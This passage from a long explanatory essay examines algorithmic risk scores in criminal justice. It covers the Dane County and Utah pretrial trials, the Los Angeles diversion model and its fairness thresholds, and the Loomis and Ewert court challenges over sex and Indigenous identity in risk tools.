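The commissioner agreed with the framework in about 70% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points. The share of people who got cash bail stayed at about 25%, so the printout mainly changed which people got it. When the commissioner and the framework disagreed, the framework was usually stricter. The printout did not clearly make the commissioner better at deciding which recommendations to reject.

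In the first analysis, Imai and colleagues found hints that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, with little effect on racial differences. These hints are weak evidence because, as Greiner and colleagues warn, with so many comparisons a few will look significant by chance.

### What if the framework had decided alone?

No defendant in the trial had their bail set by the framework alone. But researchers know what it recommended in every case, so they can put bounds on how well it could have done on its own.

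Among the 943 people whose hearings had no printout, the framework recommended cash bail for 195 to whom the commissioner gave signature bonds. In the first version of the data, only 36 of the 943 had both a signature bond and an arrest or citation for violence, so at least 159 of the 195 would have been false positives for violent crime. The framework would also have given signature bonds to 89 people on whom the commissioner imposed cash bail. Even if all 89 were harmless, following the framework would have added at least 70 false positives overall while avoiding at most 36 false negatives.

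Ben-Michael and colleagues used more information about each case to narrow the possibilities further. They found that the framework alone would have imposed significantly more needless cash bail than the commissioner did, with no significant difference in false negatives. The pattern was clearest for non-white defendants. Since the PSA does not use race, the difference by race must come from its other inputs, such as criminal history, or from the commissioner's decisions.

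Whether the commissioner or the framework is better depends on the cost ratio, here the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. By the rough counts above, the commissioner does better on violent crime if the ratio is more than 36/70, or about 0.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues' more precise method lowers this to 0.35. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the commissioner only if the ratio is at least 1.63, that is, if a needless cash bail is considerably worse than a missed court date. In the threshold formula, ratios of 0.35 and 1.63 correspond to thresholds of 26% and 62%.

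Below these ratios the evidence is inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried every ratio from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly supported using the framework alone. Philadelphia's original ratio of 10 to 1 is 0.1 when expressed this way, which is in the inconclusive range.

They also looked for the best rule for when to show the commissioner the printout. For new crime, the best rule was to show it only for people who had the violence flag and fairly high scores on both other scales. Even this rule would have reduced mistakes by only about one percentage point.

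Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to act as a Dane County judge. Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioner and made more mistakes. But it had neither the police account nor the lawyers' statements, and the result is a poor guide to what current models would do.

Cash bail also differs from detention. Some people paid it and went home, while some people with signature bonds stayed in jail because immigration or probation authorities wanted them held. A false positive in this study is therefore not always a person needlessly jailed. One commissioner heard most of the cases, so the results show how the framework compares with him, not with judges in general.

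### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers all 30 months of the trial. The printout again moved decisions modestly towards the framework's recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when he did not. Most of the others got cash bail of $500 or less.

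These changes had no detectable effect on outcomes. A new crime occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% of cases without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Before the results were known, Hanson told the researchers he would be "astonished" if the printout had no effect. He believed it had improved his decisions. He also thought that, with experience, he could partly guess the scores of people whose printouts he did not have. If so, the PSA influenced his decisions in both groups, and the trial would understate its effect.

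Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The first is that the PSA did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their cases ended, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. Selective labels weaken this evidence, because people with high scores were more likely to get cash bail and so may have spent more time in jail, where they could not miss court.

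The other explanation is that cash bail rarely changes what people do. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave badly on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect risk score could not have achieved much. Suppose that 25% of defendants would miss court on a signature bond and 20% on cash bail. Bail then prevents one missed date in five, so the threshold c / (e × h) is five times what it would be if bail always worked. If cash bail does a tenth as much harm as a missed court date, the threshold is 50% instead of 10%.

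Before these results were available, Dane County planned to print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports the disappointing findings and notes that the trial found no harm, but still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use.

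### Stricter judges in Utah

A similar trial in four Utah counties shows how much the effect of a score depends on the judges who receive it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from the trial. Utah judges made the first release decision from written files, without a hearing, and were much stricter than the PSA's recommendations. In cases where judges did not receive the PSA report, the PSA recommended release without bail for about 66% of defendants, but judges granted it to only 18%. When judges received the report, they granted it to about 24%.

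A rule that forced judges to follow the recommendations would therefore have had opposite effects in the two places. In Dane County, the share of people released without cash bail would have fallen from about 75% to 64%. In Utah it would have risen from 18% to 66%. So whether judges should be free to override a score depends partly on whether they are stricter or more lenient than its recommendations, and on which kind of mistake is worse.

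Imai and colleagues also argue that courts need a score that takes account of whether bail would make any difference. Their proposed "triage score" would estimate the chance that a defendant belongs to each of four groups:

- **Safe:** no new arrest with or without cash bail.
- **Preventable:** a new arrest only without cash bail.
- **Hopeless:** a new arrest either way.
- **Backlash:** a new arrest only with cash bail, for example because time in jail cost the person a job.

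A risk score doesn't distinguish preventable defendants from hopeless ones, although cash bail helps only with the preventable ones. A court using a triage score could also decide how bad it would be to impose bail that proved unnecessary. In the Utah data, the greater the loss the researchers assumed from cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA, because the report made them more lenient. Changing the other assumed losses could also change which arrangement looked better.

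Nobody can observe how the same person behaves both with and without bail, so Imai and colleagues have to assume they know everything that influenced both a judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This is plausible in Utah, where they had the same files as the judges, but it would be harder to defend in Dane County, where judges also heard from lawyers and saw the defendant. They have not yet built a triage score for any court. If cash bail changes behaviour as rarely as Danser and colleagues estimate, such a score would place most high-risk defendants in the hopeless group, whom cash bail burdens without preventing anything.

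## Los Angeles: a risk score used to offer help

The Los Angeles City Attorney's office, which prosecutes misdemeanours, wanted a risk score to help it decide which people to offer social services. Some people were repeatedly charged with minor offences, but prosecutors often overlooked their earlier cases because caseloads were heavy and records were poorly linked. A new Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion unit, which could serve 150 people, planned to arrange services for those most likely to return, often as part of a lighter outcome such as diversion from prosecution or a plea agreement with conditions. *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020), by Kit Rodolfa and colleagues, describes the score that researchers built for the unit.

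*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes what appears to be the same model, without naming the city. The researchers had ten years of records, mainly court cases and jail bookings, on 1.5 million people, and concentrated on about 400,000 who had repeated contact with the system. They turned the records into more than 3,000 inputs, trained several hundred models on earlier years and tested them on later years. They chose a random forest, the type of model Philadelphia used.

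Of the 150 people this model ranked highest, about 109 (73%) returned within six months. The city's existing method, which ranked people by how often they had recently been in contact with the system, would have found about 65, and a random draw about 7.

### Who is harmed by a mistake

A false positive in this programme is a person who is offered help but would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The mistake uses up a place but does that person little harm. A false negative is a person who gets no offer and returns on a new charge, so the main harm now falls on the people the score misses. The Los Angeles researchers therefore compared recall across groups. Recall is the share of people who later return on a new charge whom the programme would reach, or 100% minus the false negative rate.

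Comparing false negative rates directly would hide most of the inequality. By Saleiro and colleagues' figures, about 17,600 of the 400,000 people would return within six months, and the programme would reach about 0.6% of those 17,600. If it reached 1% of the people who would return in one group and 0.5% in another, the false negative rates would be 99% and 99.5%. These rates look almost equal, even though people who would return are twice as likely to get help if they are in the first group.

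Saleiro and colleagues also considered false negative rates unsuitable here, but they chose a different replacement, the share of people left off the list who later return. This was 5.6% for Black people, 4.4% for Hispanic people and 3.5% for white people, which they treated as evidence of bias. *Predictive Fairness* rejects this measure. When a programme leaves out almost everyone, the share is almost identical to the group's base rate. Giving all 150 places to a group of 100,000 people would lower its share by at most 0.15 percentage points, so no allocation could close the gap.

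### One list or separate thresholds

Suppose a programme has 150 places for two groups. Group A has 3,200 people, of whom 20% will return, and Group B has 4,800, of whom 10% will. The 150 people with the highest scores each have about an 80% chance of returning, and 120 of them are in Group A. The 40 people in Group B with the next-highest scores each have about a 60% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
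|---|---|---|
| Future returners | 640 | 480 |
| One list: places | 120 | 30 |
| One list: returners reached | 96 (15%) | 24 (5%) |
| Separate thresholds: places | 80 | 70 |
| Separate thresholds: returners reached | 64 (10%) | 48 (10%) |

With one ranked list, a returner in Group A is three times as likely to get help as one in Group B. To equalise the shares of returners who get help, the programme can raise the threshold for Group A and lower it for Group B until 40 places have moved from A to B. It then reaches 32 fewer returners in Group A and 24 more in Group B, for a total of 112 instead of 120. The share of places that go to future returners falls from 80% to about 75%. The loss is the number of places moved multiplied by the difference in risk, 40 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 8. If the next people in Group B had been almost as risky as those they replaced, the loss would have been close to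 zero.

In Los Angeles, the fairness adjustment slightly reduced the share of places that went to future returners, from 72.7% (109 people) to 70.7% (106 people). The researchers also considered larger programmes of 218 and 228 people. Extra places can raise the share reached in one group without taking help from another, but the city has to pay for them.

Equal shares may not be the right goal, because in the example they take help away from the group with the higher base rate. If that group returns to court more often because it has worse housing or less access to treatment, a city might reasonably prefer to reach more of the people in that group who will return.

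### A threshold set by capacity

The number of places set the threshold, so nobody had to decide how much worse it was to miss someone who would return than to give a place to someone who would not. On a single list, the threshold is the score of the 150th person. It would fall if the unit hired more staff and rise if more high-risk people entered the records, even if nobody's view of the two errors changed. Philadelphia's probation department, by contrast, had adjusted its cost ratio to fit its capacity.

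A person who misses the list may therefore still be worth helping. Costs still matter when a city decides how many places to fund. Suppose a place costs 2,000, a new case costs 20,000 and the help prevents one return in five. The rule c / (e × h) then gives a threshold of 2,000 / (0.2 × 20,000), or 50%. If the 151st person has a 70% chance of returning, the city should fund another place.

### Help, punishment and uses that are both

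Aequitas is a free toolkit that checks a model for differences between groups. Data scientists and officials who tried an early version complained that it offered too many measures and no guidance on choosing among them. Its developers responded with a "fairness tree", a series of questions about the decision. One is whether the intervention will help people or hurt them. The user should compare false positives across groups if it is punitive and false negatives if it is assistive.

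Under this rule, the same score can disadvantage different groups depending on how officials use it. COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often and missed white reoffenders more often. Wrong flags matter if a flag can lead to jail. If Broward had used the scores to offer counselling instead, white defendants would have had the stronger complaint.

Many interventions both help and restrict people. Officials meant Philadelphia's intensive supervision to help, but an audit that treated it as assistive for that reason would have overlooked the people who went to jail because of it. The Los Angeles programme could pose a similar problem if someone accepted a plea agreement with conditions and then failed to meet them.

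An intervention can also help one person and burden another. Saleiro and colleagues describe housing inspections as punitive, because a landlord may have to pay fines and repair costs. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) treats inspections in San Jose as assistive, because they protect tenants from dangerous buildings. Both descriptions are accurate, so an audit should check whether the model misses dangerous buildings more often in poor areas and whether it subjects some landlords to more needless inspections than others.

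Saleiro and colleagues compared both kinds of error for a model that predicts which police officers will have a harmful encounter with the public. The department used the model to choose officers for training or counselling. Checking both kinds of error is sensible in mixed cases, but it brings back the conflict between fairness measures seen in Broward. Officials then have to decide how bad each error is, which the fairness tree cannot determine.

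Whether an agency is helping or punishing people may also affect which evidence it should use. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) examines whether evidence would still be predictive in a world without the injustice behind it. Past arrests may not be, where they reflect poverty or heavy policing. On this view, there is reason for caution about using such evidence to punish people, but its link to injustice can strengthen the case for using it to direct support.

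### Small losses in four other programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani tested separate thresholds on four more problems. In each, the programme could help only a limited number of people, buildings or projects.

| Setting | Places | Predicted outcome | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | Jail booking within a year | 12% | Race |
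| Housing inspections, San Jose | 500 | Violation within a year | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for students, El Salvador | 10,000 | Leaving school | 25% | Age for school grade |
| Crowdfunding for US classrooms | 1,000 | Project not fully funded | 24% | School poverty |

They chose thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later one. Before the adjustment, the model in Johnson County reached a 50% larger share of white returners than of non-white returners, and the gap among students in El Salvador was even larger. Separate thresholds greatly reduced the gaps, and the share of places that went to true positives changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings. The results for El Salvador are the least certain because they come from only a few test periods.

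Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani suggest two reasons for the small losses. A programme with few places selects from near the top of the list, where many people just below the threshold will also have the bad outcome, so swapping in a few of them loses little. The models may also have predicted about equally well for each group near the top. Further down the list, fewer people will return to jail, so an agency would have to move the thresholds further to close the same gap. This remains a hypothesis, since the loss in Johnson County was negligible at every list size they tried.

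If they are right, that helps explain why Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a larger loss in Broward, where their model court detained 30% of defendants. The two studies also measured loss differently. The Broward figure is a 7% rise in violent crime among people the court released. By that method, the adjustment in Los Angeles would raise the number of missed returners from about 17,491 to 17,494, or 0.02%. A programme with 150 places can hardly change that total, however it allocates them. The small losses in Los Angeles therefore do not show that a court could equalise error rates in detention with as little loss. The proposal by Wu and colleagues to limit gaps in false negative rates also suits programmes that offer help better than it suits detention.

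### Does help work best for the people at highest risk?

As with bail, a high risk score does not mean that intervening would make a difference. If help would lower one person's risk from 80% to 76% and another's from 40% to 30%, the second person should get the place, even though the first has a much higher risk score.

*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which Johnson County tested this. A mental health team contacted people with high, medium and low scores without knowing which group each person was in. The largest effects appeared in the highest-risk group, although the researchers had suspected that these people might need more help than the team could give.

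| Highest-risk group, following year | Without outreach | Estimated effect of outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points |
| Average days in jail | 44 | −12 |

Only the increase in the use of services was clearly larger than chance would explain. The trial was fairly small, with about 500 people in the highest-risk group, and the pandemic disrupted both policing and outreach. The trial supports offering help to high-risk people, but it is only weak evidence that doing so keeps them out of jail.

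*Reducing Re-Arrests Through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach*, a separate study by Batistich, Evans and Phillips of outreach to people leaving the county's jail, found larger effects for people with symptoms of severe mental illness but no history of mental healthcare. A model that relies on past contact with services could easily overlook them.

Results from other fields vary. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports an experiment that tested reminders to renew financial aid among over 53,000 college students. Reminders worked best for students with a middling chance of renewing, and targeting the students least likely to renew was counterproductive. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examines five randomised trials, including ones on job training, class sizes and cash grants to poor families. People at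 higher risk gained more on average in most of the trials, but gains varied widely among people with the same risk.

An agency would do better to rank people by how much they would benefit from help, if it could predict this accurately. Sharma and Wilder found that most of the trials lacked the data to predict this. Risk is easier to predict because an agency can learn it from ordinary records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that there can be moral reasons to put the people at greatest risk first, even if others would gain more.

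If the available services work better for one group than another, reaching 10% of the returners in each group will not benefit the groups equally.

### Separate thresholds and American law

Using separate thresholds by race is legally risky even when the programme offers help, because a public agency that allocates benefits by race could face the same strict scrutiny as a court that uses race-specific thresholds for detention.

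*Predictive Fairness* discusses *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against New Haven in 2009. The city had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. Legal scholars disagree about what the ruling means for algorithms. One possible distinction is that New Haven changed its plans after people had taken the exam, whereas an agency can choose its thresholds before it scores anyone. But the agency would still be using race to decide who gets a place.

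Choosing the fairest of many accurate models would avoid separate thresholds, but this may not be enough. In the initial Johnson County test, every model had a significant racial gap before adjustment.

Los Angeles has also offered help without ranking individuals. The unit that commissioned the score also created LA DOOR, an outreach programme, according to the *Criminal Justice* page of the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. *Implementation and Outcome Evaluation of LA DOOR* (Labriola, Sobol and colleagues, 2023) reports that a team visited five places with persistent open-air drug use, one each weekday, and enrolled 1,102 people in about three years. This approach doesn't need separate thresholds for different racial groups, but the choice of places can still favour one group over another, and the team can miss people who need help in other places.

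## Loomis and Ewert: two court challenges over group identity

Eric Loomis, a prisoner in Wisconsin, complained that his COMPAS scores took account of his sex. Jeffrey Ewert, a prisoner in Canada, made almost the opposite complaint, that the prison service had assessed him with tools developed mostly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. Loomis lost in 2016, and Ewert won in part in 2018.

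### Loomis's sentence

According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the shooting charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

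The judge received a background report with COMPAS scores that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

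Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process in three ways. COMPAS was secret, so he could not check its accuracy. It described groups, so his sentence was not individualized. It also took sex into account. His lawyer's opening brief (Rosenberg 2015) put the argument about sex first.

Nobody in court could say how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that men and women answered the same questions, and that COMPAS then compared each person with a "norming" group of their own sex.

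The two methods would tend to have opposite effects. If being male is a risk factor, a man scores higher than a woman who gives the same answers. But if COMPAS ranks people within their own sex, the same answers might make a man riskier than 60% of men and a woman riskier than 75% of women. On a ten-point scale, he would score 7 and she would score 8. If the state was right, the use of sex probably lowered Loomis's score.

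### What the court decided

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin did not settle which account was correct. It reasoned that using sex promotes accuracy because men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignores sex will misclassify both. This is a good argument for treating sex as a risk factor but a poor one for ranking people within their own sex. Such a ranking hides the difference between men's and women's reoffending rates from a judge who reads the scores as comparable.

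The court also held that Loomis had not shown, by clear and convincing evidence, that the judge relied on sex, which is hard to prove when the formula is secret. Loomis had not claimed that using sex violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, so the court did not decide that question.

It did restrict how judges use the scores. They may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings:

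- the developer keeps the weights secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin;
- it was designed for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

None of the warnings mentions sex.

The restrictions are less strict than they sound. The court allowed judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk people from prison, which is a decision about whether to imprison them, and a person with a high score loses that chance to avoid prison. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said it would have been the same without the scores, which any judge can say afterwards.

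Northpointe had asked to file a brief explaining its tool, but the court refused. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, so Wisconsin's judges could keep using the scores with the warnings attached.

### How leaving out sex can make a score wrong

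Suppose that 1,000 people have the same criminal record. Of the 750 men, 40% will be rearrested, and of the 250 women, 20% will. A blind model sees identical records and gives everyone the overall rate:

0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%.

This overstates the women's risk by 15 percentage points and understates the men's by 5. Auditors would find the error only if they separated the results by sex, because 350 of the 1,000 people in the whole group are rearrested, exactly as predicted.

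If a court detains everyone who scores above 30%, it would detain all 250 women using the blind score, although their true risk is well below 30% and 200 of them would not be rearrested. Using an aware score, it would release them. If the threshold were 38%, the court would release all the men using the blind score, but would detain them if it knew their true risk.

The errors are unequal because there are three times as many men as women. Including sex would raise each man's score by 5 points and lower each woman's by 15. The women's blind scores also depend on the share of men in the data. If half the people were women, the blind score would be 30%, even if no woman's behaviour changed.

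The same arithmetic explains why Ewert's complaint was plausible. When a group makes up a small part of the data, a model can be badly wrong about that group and still look accurate overall. The arithmetic does not show whether the error makes the group look too dangerous or too safe. It also does not show that any given blind model has a large error, because other inputs may account for most of the difference between groups.

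### Evidence on women's scores

In *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning*, Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) studied 14,310 people in the federal system scored with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which leaves out sex. The score ranked both men and women well by risk, but at any given score, it overestimated women's chance of arrest.

COMPAS has a similar problem. Hamilton (2019), in *The Sexist Algorithm*, found that it distinguished reasonably well between those who reoffended and those who did not, among both men and women, but put too many women in the higher risk groups. ProPublica had found the same pattern in Broward County, where about 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with about 48% of women. COMPAS would produce this pattern if it ranked people within their own sex, but a score that ignored sex could produce it too. Either way, the Wisconsin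 court's assumption that COMPAS used sex in a way that made it more accurate looks doubtful.

PATTERN, the federal prison score, is closer to what the court had in mind because it has separate scales for men and women. Based on error rates in the National Institute of Justice's latest review, the general scale was about 3.3 times as likely to flag women who reoffended as women who did not, compared with 2.4 times for men. A flag was therefore somewhat stronger evidence that a woman would reoffend than that a man would.

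Separate scales did not prevent errors that differed by race. The First Step Act, the 2018 law that created PATTERN, requires the Justice Department to revalidate it every year. The 2021 review found that the general scales predicted too much reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white ones, while the violence scales predicted too little for some minority groups. The latest review still found the overprediction on the general scales. NPR reported in January 2022 that mistakes in applying the tool had also put about 14,000 prisoners in the wrong risk category.

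On those scales, adding race would probably have lowered the scores of many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. That is awkward for anyone who accepts the accuracy argument for including sex but rejects it for race.

### The objection to group statistics

Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, argues that courts should not use sex, or poverty and its close correlates, to decide sentences. On this view, it is discrimination to punish a man more severely because other men reoffend more often than women, even if they do. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin quoted the article to show that men reoffend more often, although Starr uses that fact to argue against using sex in sentencing.

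Starr's argument has support in constitutional law. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma's figures showed that about 2% of men and 0.18% of women aged 18 to 20 had been arrested for drunk driving. Men were about eleven times as likely to have been arrested, but the law restricted all men in that age group because of the 2%. Loomis cited the case, but it concerns equal protection, and he had not brought an equal protection claim.

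One reply is that every input to a risk score is a group statistic. A defendant with five past arrests gets a high score because other people with five past arrests reoffended. If courts may never generalise from groups, they cannot use risk scores at all. Starr can answer that a defendant is at least partly responsible for his record but not for being male. This is a real difference, but defendants are not responsible for their age either, and most risk scores count age heavily.

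The stronger reply is that a score that leaves out sex still generalises. In the example above, the blind score judges women largely by what men do. Hamilton made this point in an earlier article, which the Wisconsin court quoted, saying that the failure to consider sex when predicting reoffending "itself is unjust". Skeem and colleagues also warn that a sex-neutral score may lead courts to treat women too harshly.

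This reply is convincing where a score decides who receives supervision or loses early-release credit, because those decisions are supposed to depend on risk. It is weaker for the length of a sentence, which also depends on what the offender deserves. A man and a woman who commit the same crime with the same record may pose different risks while being equally to blame. The Wisconsin court's restrictions rest on a similar distinction, since it thought risk scores were poorly suited to deciding how severe a sentence should be.

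### Why many people treat race differently

Few people who want sex in a risk score also want race in it. One reason is that American courts examine classifications by race more strictly than those by sex. In *Buck v. Davis*, decided seven months after *Loomis*, the US Supreme Court granted relief to a Texas death row prisoner whose own lawyer had called a psychologist who testified that Black people were statistically more likely to be violent. The Court objected to punishing anyone for an immutable characteristic. Read literally, that principle would also cover sex, but the Court was concerned with race and with a long-standing stereotype of Black men as violent.

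Other reasons for treating race differently from sex do not depend on legal doctrine. Including sex usually helps women, and few people think the state has historically oppressed men as a group. Including race could raise the scores of people the state has treated badly for centuries. The outcome data are also more suspect for race, because any difference in policing would appear as a difference in risk in a model that includes race. Policing may distort the figures for men and women too, but researchers find large sex differences in violence by many other measures.

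PATTERN shows that these reasons can conflict. If a blind score overstates Black prisoners' risk, leaving out race protects them from an explicit racial classification but keeps some of them from getting early release. Whether the protection justifies the lost releases depends on how much harm the classification itself does, which a revalidation study cannot measure.

### Estimating with race, then averaging it out

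Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, propose a way to use race that gives two people with the same record the same score. The developer includes race when estimating the model, so that other inputs do not absorb its effect. When scoring people, the developer replaces each person's race with the population average.

Suppose, for example, that there are 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and that 75 of the Black defendants and 25 of the white defendants have a criminal record. A record raises the chance of missing court by 10 percentage points. For some other reason, perhaps longer journeys to court, Black defendants are also 10 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same record.

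| | Aware score (actual rate) | Blind score | Race averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, no record | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| White, record | 20% | 27.5% | 25% |
| Black, no record | 20% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Black, record | 30% | 27.5% | 25% |
| Gap between average Black and white scores | 15 points | 7.5 points | 5 points |

The blind model adds 15 points for a record, although a record is worth only 10. It adds the other 5 because most people with a record are Black, so a record is partly a proxy for race. A model that includes race gives the correct values, 10 points for a record and 10 for race. Because half of the defendants are Black, the developer then adds half of the race effect, 5 points, to everyone's score. The remaining 5-point gap exists only because more Black defendants have a record.

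This makes the scores less accurate. Of the 100 people with a record, 27.5% miss court. The blind score matched that rate for the group as a whole, but each of them now scores 25%. Yang and Dobbie accept this loss because they consider the proxy effect unfair. They argue that their method respects equal protection better than ordinary blind models, since nobody's own race changes their score. A court might still object that the developer used race to set the weights.

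They tested the idea on data from New York City's pretrial system. Nearly all commonly used types of model contained inputs that acted as proxies for race and disadvantaged Black defendants. Averaging out race substantially reduced the number of Black defendants who would be detained, as did estimating the model on white defendants alone and applying it to everyone.

Berk and Elzarka tried essentially that second method, and in their data it increased the share of Black defendants predicted to commit violence. The studies used different places, outcomes and models, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that neither method is sure to help Black defendants. Averaging helps when Black defendants do worse than white defendants with the same record, as in the example. If they do better, the blind model gives a record too little weight, and correcting this would widen the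 gap. PATTERN's general scales may be such a case.

Averaging would not correct women's scores either. In the example with 750 men and 250 women, everyone has the same record, so there is no proxy effect to remove. Averaging out sex gives each person 35%, the same as leaving it out. A woman gets the correct 20% only if the score takes her sex into account.

### Ewert's complaint

Ewert is serving two life sentences for strangling and sexually assaulting two women, one of whom died, in separate incidents in 1984. When the Supreme Court of Canada decided *Ewert v. Canada* in 2018, he had spent more than 30 years in medium and maximum security. He challenged five assessment tools that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, had used on him. One measures psychopathy, and the others estimate the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Prison officials had considered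 some of the results when setting his security level, refusing him escorted absences and deciding whether to recommend parole.

Ewert did not claim to know that his scores were wrong. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that cultural differences probably made the tools work somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate or very serious. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners, but the trial judge found her evidence of little help.

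Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this duty covered only record-keeping, and that a risk score cannot be accurate or inaccurate because it only predicts more or less strongly. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected both arguments by seven votes to two. The government also defended the tools as more objective than a psychologist's judgement because they could be scientifically validated, which the majority considered all the more reason to require validation.

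The majority found that the service had broken the law. Officials had known of the concern since 2000 but had done no research on these five tools, although they had studied some others and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. Another section of the law requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to Indigenous people's needs. The majority read this as a duty to pursue real equality, which may require more than treating everyone the same. It also noted that an unchecked tool might understate risk and endanger the public.

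The two dissenting judges shared the concern about the service's inaction, but they thought that "information" meant facts such as age and criminal record, and that Parliament had not used this provision to require research.

### The limits of Ewert's victory

Ewert's constitutional claims failed for lack of evidence about the tools' errors. To show that using the tools was arbitrary, he had to prove that they had no rational connection to predicting risk among Indigenous prisoners, and Hart's evidence did not show this. His equality claim failed because nobody had shown that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

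The court declared that the service had broken its duty, but it did not ban the tools or overturn any decision about Ewert. To keep using them, the service had to investigate whether they worked differently for Indigenous people, and it might then have to change or abandon them. Nelligan Law's *Discrimination in Canada's Prisons* reports that the Canadian Association of Elizabeth Fry Societies, which supports women in the justice system, complained that the court had left the remedy to an agency with a long record of failing to do such research.

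The important difference between the cases is that Loomis had to prove that a judge had relied on sex through a formula he could not see, while Ewert had to prove that the prison service had not taken all reasonable steps to check its tools. In practice, Ewert needed to show that there was a credible reason to doubt the tools and that the service had done nothing about it. He did not have to prove that the tools gave wrong results. Ewert's test seems fairer, because the service has the records needed to check a score and a prisoner does not. But it came from the wording of a Canadian statute, so it does not directly help prisoners elsewhere.

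### Checking the tools

Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* describes a study conducted in response to the ruling. The study compared 653 Indigenous men and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes. Officials had classed all of them as high risk or high needs. Within five years, 16.2% of the Indigenous men and 11.9% of the white men had committed another sexual crime.

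| Chance that a reoffender outscored a non-reoffender, over ten years | Indigenous men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Static-99R | 66% | 72% |
| Static-2002R | 61% | 72% |

A tool that guessed at random would score 50%. Static-99R's predicted rates matched the Indigenous men's actual rates well, and the researchers supported its use. They did not support using Static-2002R, which overstated Indigenous men's risk. That finding comes from only 101 Indigenous men and could change with more data.

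Static-99R and Static-2002R have similar names and purposes, but only Static-99R passed, which supports the court's view that each tool needs checking. Even Static-99R ranked Indigenous men less accurately than white men, so it will tend to make more mistakes about them at most thresholds. The study also covers only a small part of Ewert's complaint, because Static-99R is a revised version of one of the five tools he challenged and Static-2002R was not among them.

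The prison service has since concentrated on a different tool, the Custody Rating Scale, which helps to decide a new prisoner's security level. Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) summarises studies, guided by a panel of outside academics, which found that the scale had predictive validity for Indigenous men and women, meaning that those with higher scores did worse. An Indigenous woman and a non-Indigenous woman with the same score could still pose different risks. The federal score that Skeem and colleagues studied also predicted well for women but overstated their risk.

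### Indigenous women and the Custody Rating Scale

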